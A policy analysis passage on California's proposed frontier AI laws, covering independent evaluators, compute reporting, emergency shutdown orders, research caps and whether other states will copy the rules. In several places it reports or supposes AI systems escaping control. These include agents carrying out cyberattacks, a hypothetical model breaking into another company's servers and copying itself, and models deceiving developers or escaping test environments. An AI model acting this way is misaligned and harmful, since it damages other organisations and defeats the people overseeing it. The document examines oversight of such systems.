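California's ordinary legislative timetable may also be too slow. A bill passed in the 2027 regular session normally takes effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses how uncertain this is. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, has urged the governor to call a special session or use existing authority.

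### Setting a minimum standard

The November report says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would draw on existing national and international standards. AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it, but it is less specific about the level of safety. Unless officials define an acceptable result, the company will be the first to judge whether it has done enough.

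Defining an acceptable test result is difficult. Suppose a state wants to stop models from helping novices grow a dangerous virus. It requires a laboratory trial, using harmless stand-ins for the virus, in which the model must make "no significant difference" to how many novices succeed. The developer recruits 100 novices. Ten of the 50 working without the model succeed, compared with 15 of the 50 working with it.

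Novices' success rate rose from 20 to 30 percent with the model's help, but the trial was so small that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 27. The model passes because the difference is not statistically significant, even though it may have made novices more than twice as likely to succeed. This rule would reward companies for running small trials. A better one would require the developer to show that any increase is no larger than a stated limit, say 10 points. A company with weak evidence would then fail and have to pay for a larger trial.

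The choice of safety tests belongs in regulations, since the best test may change several times before a legislature can amend a statute. The legislature could set the goal and let an agency choose and update the tests. California agencies usually take months to adopt a regulation and must allow at least 45 days for public comment, but an emergency procedure can put a rule into force in about two weeks, initially for 180 days.

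A state can apply such a standard to a model trained elsewhere by requiring the model to pass before it can be offered to residents. The trial could take place anywhere. This requirement is easier to defend than a rule about how the developer trains.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

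The report recommends that California license evaluators and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical skill, but it says only that the state should "consider" assigning evaluators itself. Bullock, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), praised the report and noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects evaluators and who pays them. Under AB 1, the state would select the evaluators and assign them to work inside each large developer.

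Companies can still pay for evaluations, as long as they don't choose the evaluators. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the operator, and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. California could charge developers a fee based on their research spending and use the money to pay the evaluators. The report instead suggests a surcharge on what companies pay their auditors, to finance CalCompute, a public computing service. That seems a poor choice of tax, since a company would owe more for a thorough audit than for a superficial one.

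Evaluators who work inside a company can see a problem while there is still time to fix it, whereas yearly auditors may find out months after the release. Embedded evaluators need access to unreleased models, test results, records of what models did during internal use, and model versions without the usual safeguards. They would also see many trade secrets. A California Senate committee's analysis of the 2025 version of AB 1405 lists when an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information without the client's permission, such as in response to a subpoena or an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. An evaluator who discovers something dangerous shouldn't have to wait for an inquiry, so a state should add an explicit duty to report it to a named official.

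If a developer works entirely in another state but sells in California, California officials could demand access as a condition of doing business there. The company might offer secure remote access instead of letting an evaluator work in its laboratory. That would be enough for many tests, but not for checking whether the company has shown the evaluator everything.

There may also be too few evaluators. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so they will compete for the same few people. AVERI suggests that verifiers begin by monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement, which is a sensible priority if the state can't check everything.

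### Reports on automated AI research

Officials can't regulate recursive self-improvement unless they know how much of a company's research its models already do. SB 27 would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. An independent body would verify the figures. The November report calls for a narrower figure, the amount of computing power a developer uses to automate AI development.

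A verifier could check a monthly report in four steps:

1. Compare the developer's list of chips with its purchase records and cloud bills.
2. Compare the list with electricity use at the data centers, to catch chips it omitted.
3. Draw a random sample of jobs from the software that schedules work on the chips.
4. Read the code for those jobs, question the staff who ran them, and see whether the developer put them in the right category.

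The fourth step is the hardest because the same activity can serve more than one purpose. Additional training may make a model both better at programming and less likely to deceive its users, so a developer could count it as research or as risk reduction. Customer conversations can also supply data for the next model. Without detailed accounting rules, companies will classify whatever they can as safety work, especially if the state requires them to devote a minimum share of their resources to it.

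The total for research is also a poor measure of automation, because a company could use 35 percent of its computing for research whether people or models designed the experiments. The November report's narrower figure is closer to what officials need, although they would have to define automation. They could also ask what fraction of experiments began without a person approving them, a crude measure but easy to sample.

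Monthly reporting is much faster than the quarterly summaries that SB 53 normally requires, but January's report would still arrive in February. Embedded evaluators could warn the state sooner. Publishing the reports could also show rivals how much computing a company devotes to its next model, so the state could receive exact figures in confidence and publish ranges. California could ask any large developer that sells there, wherever it is based, to report all its computing. A challenger would object that this demand reaches beyond California, but reporting burdens a company far less than a cap does.

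### Emergency orders

California can already respond to a dangerous model by suing. Bonta did so in November, seeking to hold OpenAI legally responsible for cyberattacks its agents had carried out. Such a lawsuit may deter the next incident, but it can take years and comes after the damage.

AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The November report recommended 48 hours, and SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.

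Suppose a San Francisco developer learns at 9 p.m. on a Friday that a model running in a Texas data center has broken into another company's servers and is copying itself there. Under AB 1, the developer would have to report this by 9 p.m. on Saturday. If the model had disabled a hospital's systems and endangered patients, the deadline would be 10 p.m. on Friday. The evaluator inside the company could check the logs and tell the state whether staff had contained the model. If they had not, or refused to try, the office could order the company to shut the model down.

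The machines' location in Texas would matter little, because the order would apply to a California company whose staff can switch them off remotely. If a developer had no people or property in California, the state could tell it to stop serving Californians, but the model would keep running, and getting a court in another state to enforce a wider order could take weeks. No order to the developer would shut down the copies on the other company's servers, or copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

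A mistaken order could also do harm. Hospitals and businesses increasingly depend on these models, and shutting one down without warning would interrupt their work. Officials should be able to order a narrower step first, such as cutting an internal model off from the internet or going back to an earlier version. Each order should expire within days unless a judge extends it. Courts have long let governments act in an emergency and hold the hearing afterward. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing.

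The report also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. A written plan is poor evidence of this, because software may restart automatically and cloud companies may run their own copies of a model. A timed drill in front of an evaluator would be more convincing. Bullock had expected the kill-switch proposal to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by the report's advice on emergency powers.

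The choice of agency involves a tradeoff between speed and independence. The Office of Emergency Services runs a warning center around the clock and is used to acting on incomplete information, but its experience is with fires and earthquakes, and it answers to the governor. A proposed ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, called for an independent California AI Safety Commission instead. A commission would be better protected from political pressure but would probably respond more slowly outside business hours. California could let the emergency office issue short orders and require an independent body to approve longer ones.

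### Caps on computing and self-improvement

SB 27 would let the same office limit how much computing power developers use for frontier research, delay their internal use of models that automate research, and require them to devote a minimum share of computing power to reducing risk. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that the bill could lead to direct limits on how fast capabilities advance.

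A cap on the *share* of computing used for research has a loophole. A developer that uses 35 of its 100 units of computing for research would exceed a cap of 30 percent. It could cut its research to 30 units, or it could keep all 35 and add 17 units for serving customers, which would bring the research share just under 30 percent without slowing the research. A laboratory with no customers would exceed the cap even if it did very little research. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes AB 1 and other parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional caps.

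A fixed amount would close that loophole, but it would become outdated as methods improved. If developers learned to get twice as much progress from the same computing each year, the state would have to lower the cap by about 16 percent every quarter to keep progress at the same pace. Officials would have to estimate the rate of improvement from data the companies supply, and nobody measures it very precisely.

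The evidence for a particular cap would therefore be much weaker than the evidence for an emergency order, which at least responds to something that has happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the general dilemma that a state acting too early may lock in policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. A year ago, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks self-improvement could be less than a year away. The bill's appeal depends heavily on that forecast.

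California lawmakers have also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as part of a package on human oversight and emergency shutdown. A moratorium is simpler because it requires no quarterly calculations, but someone must still define self-improvement. Developers already use models to write code and choose experiments, so a definition that covers all of that would stop much ordinary research. If the definition covers only a system that designs its successor with no human input, a company could avoid the moratorium by having one person approve everything.

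Caps also reach less far than a state's other powers, because a state will probably lose in court if it tries to limit research outside its borders. California has more influence than other states because most leading developers are there, though a strict enough cap would give them a reason to leave. The least risky course would be to start the monthly reports now and write the conditions for a cap into the law, so that officials could act quickly if the reports showed automation speeding up.

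### Finding staff and protecting secrets

Even the simpler powers need expert staff. Suppose California placed six evaluators at each of five large developers and kept 20 specialists at the emergency office. At $500,000 per person, including benefits and equipment, the 50 staff would cost $25 million a year. If the developers split this evenly, each would pay a $5 million fee. That is 5 percent of research spending for a company just above AB 1's $100 million threshold but 0.05 percent for one that spends $10 billion, so the fee should rise with spending.

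A state as large as California can manage the cost, but hiring is harder. The governor earns roughly $250,000 a year, and an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. The state would need an exception to its normal pay scales, but there is precedent, since its public pension fund already pays senior investment managers more than the governor. Carnegie's list of contributors illustrates the competition for experts. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. AB 1 includes a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could employ such experts if the legislature funds it properly.

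Former employees of AI companies would be among the best recruits as inspectors, but they would also be the most likely to have friends, shares or future job prospects at the companies they inspect. A ban on owning shares is easy to enforce. A long ban on returning to the industry would discourage many good applicants, so it seems more realistic to set a shorter ban, perhaps a year, and rotate inspectors between companies.

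Security is a less familiar problem for a state agency. If evaluators copied test results and model weights onto state computers, they would create a new target for thieves. They should do most of their work on the developer's systems, while the state keeps its own record of what they found. This gives the company some opportunity to interfere, but it reduces the risk that the state will leak a dangerous model and cause the sort of disaster it was trying to prevent.

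Classified information is the hardest limit on what states can test. A tester can't judge whether a model gives useful advice on a nuclear weapon without knowing which advice is correct, and much of that knowledge is secret. Some state emergency officials hold federal security clearances, but the federal government decides who gets a clearance and what they may see, so a state in a dispute with the White House can't count on federal cooperation.

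### OpenAI's objection and the replies

OpenAI bases much of its case for federal testing on this limit. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argues that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. He says federal experts have the resources, access to classified systems and capacity to work closely with developers, and he wants a stronger CAISI at the center of testing. He also warns that a patchwork of state rules would divert money from safety work, particularly at small companies, and could in effect let one state make security decisions for the whole country.

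Lehane does support state laws that require safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and he hopes that matching state laws will lead to a national standard. The disagreement is over how far an audit can go before it becomes the kind of technical review he would leave to the federal government. AB 1's embedded evaluators would probably go further than he would accept from a state, and SB 27's caps certainly would.

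Supporters of the bills mostly reply that nobody else is doing the job. Newsom's order describes federal action as "not forthcoming". Bauer-Kahan argues that public accountability can't depend on companies' willingness to share information. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work on standards, verification and shutdown powers from January, says companies "do not get to grade their own safety." Becker argues that the country will not win an AI race by building a system it can't understand or control. These are good reasons for someone to act soon, but a state would still need a way to test for a nuclear or biological danger without the necessary secrets.

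But events since July have weakened OpenAI's proposal. Lehane expected a federal testing framework by early August. The administration finished one but has kept it secret, and the framework tests only cyber capability. The federal testing center has since come under closer White House direction. If a state left all testing to Washington today, it couldn't see the results for some risks, and no test would be required for others.

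Lehane's argument is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. Federal experts are better placed to judge a model's help with nuclear weapons, the most dangerous biology and attacks by foreign governments. But a capable state evaluator without a security clearance could mostly tell from the company's logs whether a model escaped its test environment, deceived its developer or began running its own experiments. For the classified subjects, a state could require proof that a qualified federal tester had examined the model, and set a fallback in case the federal government declined to test it or to share the result.

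Not everyone in the industry shares Lehane's view. Mowshowitz lists two OpenAI employees who welcome both bills and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will support them, though none of them speaks for their employer. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the November report. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments will need to define the "safe frontier" in law in 2027, a position compatible with state or federal rules.

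### Withholding a model from one state

A developer that dislikes a state's rules could refuse to offer its model there. In 2023 OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop using Italians' data, and restored it about four weeks later after making changes. The dispute ended quickly in part because the changes cost OpenAI little.

A developer deciding whether to leave an American state would make the same comparison of costs. California accounts for about 14 percent of the U.S. economy. If a developer earned $10 billion a year from American customers in proportion to each state's economy, leaving California would cost it $1.4 billion a year. It would be very unlikely to leave to avoid evaluators and reports costing $50 million. Leaving Vermont would cost only about $15 million a year, so the company could leave over the same rules if no other state had them.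 A research cap that cost the developer $3 billion a year in delayed products could make leaving even California worthwhile.

Most leading developers, though, could not avoid AB 1 just by refusing to sell in California. It covers internal use, so a company with its laboratory in San Francisco would have to comply even if it had no customers in the state. To avoid the rules, it would have to move its research and persuade its staff to move too. A developer based in Texas could leave the California market much more easily, which is a reason for California not to make its rules much stricter than the danger justifies.

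A developer's withdrawal would also hurt the state, because its hospitals and utilities would lose one of the best tools for finding flaws in their software while attackers elsewhere could still use it. Residents would blame the legislature as well as the company, and some would use software that disguises their location to get around the block. Instead of leaving, a developer might release its new model in California a few months late, which would cost it less and still put pressure on lawmakers.

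A state can make this less likely by promising to decide quickly. For example, it could let a release go ahead after 30 days unless officials have identified a specific danger in writing. The 30 days should start only when the evaluators have everything they asked for. Otherwise, a company could use up the time by sending documents late.

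## Judging whether other states will follow California

California's rules can spread beyond the state in two ways. Companies may apply them everywhere because separate practices would cost more (the California effect), and other legislatures may pass similar laws (policy diffusion). Either can happen without the other. Anyone in the country can read the safety framework that a developer publishes to satisfy California, but so far only a few legislatures have passed matching laws. Ohio has no frontier law, for example, so its attorney general could not use one against a developer that ignored its framework. Shutdown orders and limits on computing look much less likely to spread in either way.

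### When companies apply one state's rule everywhere

The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's vehicle-emission standards. He argued that companies that already meet a strict rule in a large market often support the same rule elsewhere, because it then burdens their competitors too. The law professor Anu Bradford studied a European version in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She set out five conditions under which companies extend one government's rule to all their customers:

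1. *Market size.* Leaving the market would cost more than complying.
2. *Regulatory capacity.* The government has the expertise and legal power to enforce the rule.
3. *Strictness.* The rule demands more than other governments' rules do.
4. *An inelastic target.* Whatever the rule regulates can't easily move out of reach. Consumers mostly stay where they live, for example, while investors can send their money abroad.
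5. *Non-divisibility.* Keeping a separate version for each market would be illegal, technically hard or too expensive.

Two rules that California might impose give very different results.

| Condition | Duty to publish a safety framework | Ban on deploying a model in California |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Met | Met |
| Regulatory capacity | Partly met; the state can sue, but has few expert staff | Weak until the state has its own evaluators |
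| Strictness | Barely met; leading developers already published frameworks | Met |
| Inelastic target | Mostly met | Met for customers in the state |
| Non-divisibility | Met; one public document covers the model | Usually not met; a company can block users by location |

Whether a California rule changes what developers do in other states depends mostly on non-divisibility, meaning how hard it is to comply in California alone. A developer tests a model's dangerous capabilities once, before it has customers in any particular state, so it would save almost nothing by writing a framework only for California. A deployment ban is easy to confine to one state, just as OpenAI kept serving other countries when it cut off Italy in 2023. But Californians would still be exposed to a cyberattack or a pathogen that someone in Nevada had made with the banned model.

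Open-weight models are an exception. A company might have to withhold the weights from everyone to be sure of obeying California's ban, which would then affect the whole country.

Even some disclosure rules are divisible, meaning that developers can comply with them in one state and not in others. Developers send critical safety incident reports confidentially to a named state office, and they don't have to send them to states that don't require them. Officials in Ohio may therefore learn nothing about an incident that a developer reported to California officials within days.

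California's power over developers based there doesn't depend on its market. An emergency order under AB 1 could affect a San Francisco company's customers everywhere, but the state would be using its ordinary authority over a local business.

Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* said companies would probably treat the state's rules as a de facto national standard. It also reported that Newsom was using state purchasing to influence companies that want government contracts, although several policy specialists doubted that his order had much legal force. The California effect on frontier safety is real but easy to overstate, because SB 53 mostly extended an existing practice.

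### How laws spread between legislatures

Researchers usually distinguish four reasons why one government adopts another's policy:

- *Learning.* Lawmakers see that the policy worked. SB 53 has produced few public results to learn from yet.
- *Imitation.* Lawmakers copy a prominent state whether or not they know the results.
- *Competition.* Lawmakers worry about losing business to a state with lighter rules, or hope to attract it with lighter rules of their own.
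- *Pressure.* A higher level of government rewards or punishes the choice, as the December 2025 order tries to do with broadband money. The academic literature calls this coercion.

To measure these influences, researchers use event-history models, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients survive. The data contain one row for each state in each year until the state adopts the law, after which it drops out. The model estimates *p*, the chance that a state still without the law adopts it that year. A simple version is:

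log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁ × (neighboring states with the law) + *b*₂ × (political similarity to states with the law)

If *b*₁ were 0.5, each additional neighbor would multiply the odds of adoption by about 1.65. One more neighbor would raise a state's chance from 3 percent to about 5 percent.

Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought the method to this field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. They found that a state was more likely to start a lottery when more of its neighbors had one, when its finances were poor and when an election was near. But a neighbor effect is hard to interpret, because lawmakers might be copying the state next door or trying to stop their residents from crossing the border to buy tickets.

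Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tried to separate the four mechanisms in a 2008 study of smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They used a different measure for each, such as whether the nearest larger city had already acted for imitation. They found evidence for all four, but the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and large cities imitated less than smaller ones. If states behave similarly, California's prestige may lead a few states to copy its law early but have little effect after that. Cities and states differ enough that this is only suggestive.

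A more recent study by Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim, covering more than 700 state policies over seven decades, is more relevant to AI. From 1950 to 2000, a state's neighbors were among the best predictors of what it would adopt, but party politics has since become the strongest predictor. This suggests that a California law will spread mainly among Democratic-controlled states unless the issue becomes less partisan.

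The record of frontier laws is too short for a proper model, but it gives a crude rate. Fifty states could have passed a frontier law in 2025, and two did. Of the remaining 48, one did in 2026. That is three adoptions in 98 chances, or about 3 percent a year. If the rate stayed the same, about three of the other 47 states would pass one by the end of 2028.

### Two precedents from California

A similar calculation would have failed badly for data-breach notification. California passed the first notification law in September 2002, requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data. No other state had followed by the end of 2004, so a forecaster would have predicted almost no adoptions in 2005, but about twenty states passed laws that year.

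A scandal led other states to follow California in requiring companies to disclose data breaches. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as California law required, and told roughly 110,000 people elsewhere only after a public outcry. The California effect had failed because a company can easily send letters to one state and not another. This gave other legislatures an obvious reason to pass their own laws. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to do so, in 2018.

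In consumer privacy, by contrast, later states mostly built on the structure of Virginia's law rather than California's. California passed a broad privacy act in June 2018, giving residents the right to see and delete the data companies hold about them and to stop its sale. It lets people sue over some data breaches and, after a ballot measure in 2020, has a dedicated privacy agency. Virginia passed a lighter law in March 2021, and Reuters reported that year that Amazon had drafted the bill. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 30 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

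| | Breach notification | Consumer privacy |
|---|---|---|
| California's law passed | September 2002 | June 2018 |
| States with a law at the end of the third year after | About 22 | 3 |
| States with a law at the end of the sixth year after | About 44 | 19 |
| Usual model for later states | California's basic duty | Virginia's lighter law |
| All fifty states | 2018 | Not reached |

The privacy count leaves out Florida, whose law covers only a few very large companies. Not every later state chose a light version. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House approved a bill that would bar companies from collecting more data than they need, according to GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026).

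Breach notification was a narrow duty that voters could understand at once, and companies with customers in California already had procedures for it. A broad privacy law changes how companies earn money, which gives them more reason to promote a milder alternative. Legislatures also passed breach laws without waiting for proof that they worked. Most states already had one by 2011, when a leading study by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

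Like breach notification laws, SB 53 is a disclosure rule that costs companies little to follow. It is also already as light as the leading companies wanted, so they have had less need to promote a milder version in another state. A stronger law such as AB 1 would be closer to California's privacy act, and Illinois's law could then become the milder alternative that companies promote elsewhere, as Virginia's did for privacy. This has already begun in Massachusetts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI, which opposes a stricter proposal there, urged lawmakers to consider a yearly audit like Illinois's.

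Colorado offers a warning to any state that hopes to lead. Its 2024 anti-discrimination law looked like a model for the country, but Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025 and other states turned to narrower rules. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a lobby group for startups, Colorado replaced the law on May 14, 2026, before it had taken effect. (Jung's June commentary still described the replacement as awaiting a signature.)

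### The states that have acted

New York and Illinois are the clear followers. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls New York's rewrite of its act a rapid example of the "Sacramento effect", named after California's capital. ABC News reported that the Illinois bill drew nearly unanimous support, which means many Republicans voted for it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the signing as part of a push for a national framework built by states.

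According to CSIS, American and international rules are similar because the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups helped draft many of them, and because state lawmakers consulted one another. CSIS calls this "coevolution". The three laws are therefore not independent judgments that the policy works. The companies' interests also fit Vogel's argument. According to Engine, OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but endorsed the Illinois one, calling it a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the national standard. A company that already complies in California loses little when Illinois passes the same duties, and gains some protection against having to meet a different set.

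Connecticut adopted only part of the package. Its 39-section law deals mostly with other subjects, such as chatbots and hiring, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the law bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risk and report a substantial danger, but it is not a framework law like the other three. Virginia has gone less far, with a 2026 law ordering a study of independent verification organizations.

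The three enacted laws cover about a fifth of the country's people and a quarter of its economy, based on 2024 figures from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

| State | Population | Share of US population | Economic output | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 39.4 million | 11.6% | $4.10 trillion | 14.1% |
| New York | 19.9 million | 5.8% | $2.30 trillion | 7.9% |
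| Illinois | 12.7 million | 3.7% | $1.14 trillion | 3.9% |
| All three | 72.0 million | 21.2% | $7.54 trillion | 25.8% |

Adding Massachusetts would raise the totals to about 23 and 29 percent. The laws influence companies more than these shares suggest, because they already apply to developers that serve the whole country. Their political protection is weaker than the shares imply, though, since the three states have only 6 of the 100 senators who would vote on federal preemption. A fourth or fifth state might change little in what developers publish, but it would give more members of Congress a law from their own state to defend.

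### Massachusetts and Michigan

Massachusetts could be the next state to follow California, and its proposal has become stricter since it was introduced. The original bill, S. 2630, copied California's text. On July 24, 2026, the state Senate instead approved a provision under which the most capable models would have to undergo catastrophic-risk testing by independent evaluators. Developers would have to hire the evaluators every four months, PYMNTS reports. Unlike the Illinois auditor, these evaluators would examine the models directly.

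Anthropic and safety groups support the provision, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to set the country's most stringent state safeguards. The provision is easier to pass with the companies split than it would be if they all opposed it, but the split also shows that the consensus behind the California text doesn't extend to outside testing.

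The provision may fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Senators attached it to a $575 million economic development package that also contains a disputed change to a tax-rebate law (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The House had passed its own version of the package 148 to 2, without frontier rules. A House member, Mr. Cusack of Braintree, had proposed a frontier transparency act (Massachusetts Legislature, *Amendment #166 to H5562*), so the idea has at least some support in the House.

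Negotiators from both chambers have had the package since July 30 and still had not reached an agreement on December 3. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the session ends on January 5, 2027, and that the bill won't carry over. The bill probably has a less than even chance of passing, because the House would have to accept a disputed provision it never voted for, in a bill with other problems, within a month.

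Michigan's HB 4668 is further from passage. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on their models over the previous year. They would have to hire outside auditors but could decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS said in its survey through June 2026 that the bill was not close to final approval and might lose its audit requirement, as California's did. The state's two-year legislative session ends this month, so a sponsor will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

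There is some demand for regulation in Michigan. In September the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, joined 25 others in asking Congress to regulate the industry immediately, according to The Alpena News' *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). But appealing to Congress is much easier for a state official than fighting over a state law, and Nessel's appeal is weak evidence of how Michigan's legislators would vote.

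### What happened in Republican-led states

Several Republican lawmakers sponsored bills much like California's, so party control alone doesn't explain what Republican-led states do. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, along with summaries of their risk assessments (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). Bills in Nebraska and Tennessee also combined duties for frontier AI developers with protections for children.

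The White House intervened in all three states. On February 12, its intergovernmental affairs office sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable". Officials had already talked to Fiefia several times without suggesting changes that would satisfy them, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Utah House then set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported.

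Tennessee State Senator Ken Yager told a committee on April 7 that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a call that morning. The amendment removed the duties concerning frontier AI and kept the rules for chatbots. Nebraska lawmakers also narrowed their bill to chatbots, according to the April report in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| State | Proposal | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
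| Utah | Frontier and child-safety plans, whistleblower protection | Set aside in the House |
| Tennessee | Frontier and chatbot rules | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Nebraska | Frontier risk management and transparency | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Florida | Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights" | House refused to advance it |
| Missouri | Broad AI liability bill | Met resistance over broadband funds |
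| Louisiana | Several AI bills | Shelved |
| Texas | General AI law passed in 2025 | In force since January 1; no frontier framework duty |

PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists six of these states, all but Texas, as targets of White House lobbying. Federal funding gave the lobbying some force. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Missouri's bill faced concern over $900 million in federal broadband funds.

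It is harder to say how many of these bills would have passed otherwise. Tennessee provides the best evidence of an effect, because the sponsor himself explained the change. In Florida, House Speaker Danny Perez already preferred to let federal regulators lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Most AI bills also fail without federal opposition. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 in 2025, and 145 of them, about 12 percent, became law, according to The Next Web (2026). The White House probably stopped one or two of the frontier bills that failed in 2026, but not all of them.

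Republican resistance may also be weaker than these results imply. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) cites a Vanderbilt University poll in which more Republicans than Democrats favored regulating AI. Tennessee lawmakers have accepted very strict rules in another area, where Engine says they made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, among other things. Child safety laws are easier to defend because the December 2025 order exempts them from the administration's proposal to override state laws.

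All these setbacks came before the summer's disclosures about AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems. Most legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then, so the sessions that open in January 2027 will be the first real test of whether the incidents affect lawmakers as ChoicePoint did. The effect may well be smaller, because the ChoicePoint thieves took ordinary people's records and each letter told someone that they were personally at risk, while few voters have felt any harm from a model that escaped its test environment. The administration has begun testing models itself, which could make a state law seem more reasonable to Republicans or less necessary.

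### How far each kind of rule is likely to spread

As long as California's law stands, the California effect should remain strong for disclosure rules, and large developers will almost certainly keep publishing one framework for the whole country. Legislatures will probably follow more slowly. If Congress doesn't preempt them, three to eight more states might pass laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports by the end of 2028. The lower figure continues the 2025–2026 rate, and the higher one allows for faster adoption because of the summer's incidents and some companies' preference for familiar text. Most of the new states would probably have Democratic legislatures. Adoption by all fifty would probably take a disaster, a long period of federal inaction, or perhaps both.

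Some of those laws may also require audits, since Illinois has passed an audit requirement and several companies accept it. State-run testing is less likely to spread. Few states could pay for their own evaluators, and the dispute in Massachusetts shows that large developers will fight evaluation requirements even when they get to hire the evaluators.

Shutdown powers and limits on computing have a much weaker record. No state has enacted either for frontier models. As of June 2026, CSIS had found no shutdown requirement in any of the California, Illinois, Michigan or New York bills that followed Newsom's 2024 veto. Even if AB 1 and SB 27 both pass, perhaps only one or two other states will have similar laws by the end of 2028, and it is entirely possible that none will.

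Competition between states is the main obstacle to computing limits. Texas and Virginia would not want to drive away their large data-center industries. Vermont could adopt limits without risking such an industry, but it has no frontier research for them to restrict. A shutdown power is more useful to a state like Vermont because it could at least stop a company from serving residents, though the company could comply without changing anything in the other 49 states.

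Computing limits also depend more than disclosure rules on other states adopting them, because a laboratory can move to a state without a cap. California therefore shouldn't assume that a strict cap will persuade its neighbors to follow. A cap would be less risky if several states with major laboratories or data centers had committed to one first.

Several developments would justify changing these estimates:

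- Massachusetts keeps independent evaluations in the final package. That would show that outside testing can pass in a second chamber despite opposition from OpenAI and Google, and other legislatures could copy the text within months.
- Indiana or Iowa passes a frontier law. Both border Illinois, and Republicans control both legislatures, so adoption there would be better evidence that the issue had crossed party lines than adoption in New Jersey.
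- Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee revives its frontier duties in 2027 and the White House stays out of the way.
- Lawmakers elsewhere begin copying AB 1's emergency orders before California has passed them. A bill's introduction would mean little, but votes on the floor would suggest that shutdown powers were spreading faster than disclosure laws did.
- A developer releases a model everywhere except California, or moves its main research laboratory out of the state. Either would weaken the case for expecting companies to extend strict rules voluntarily.
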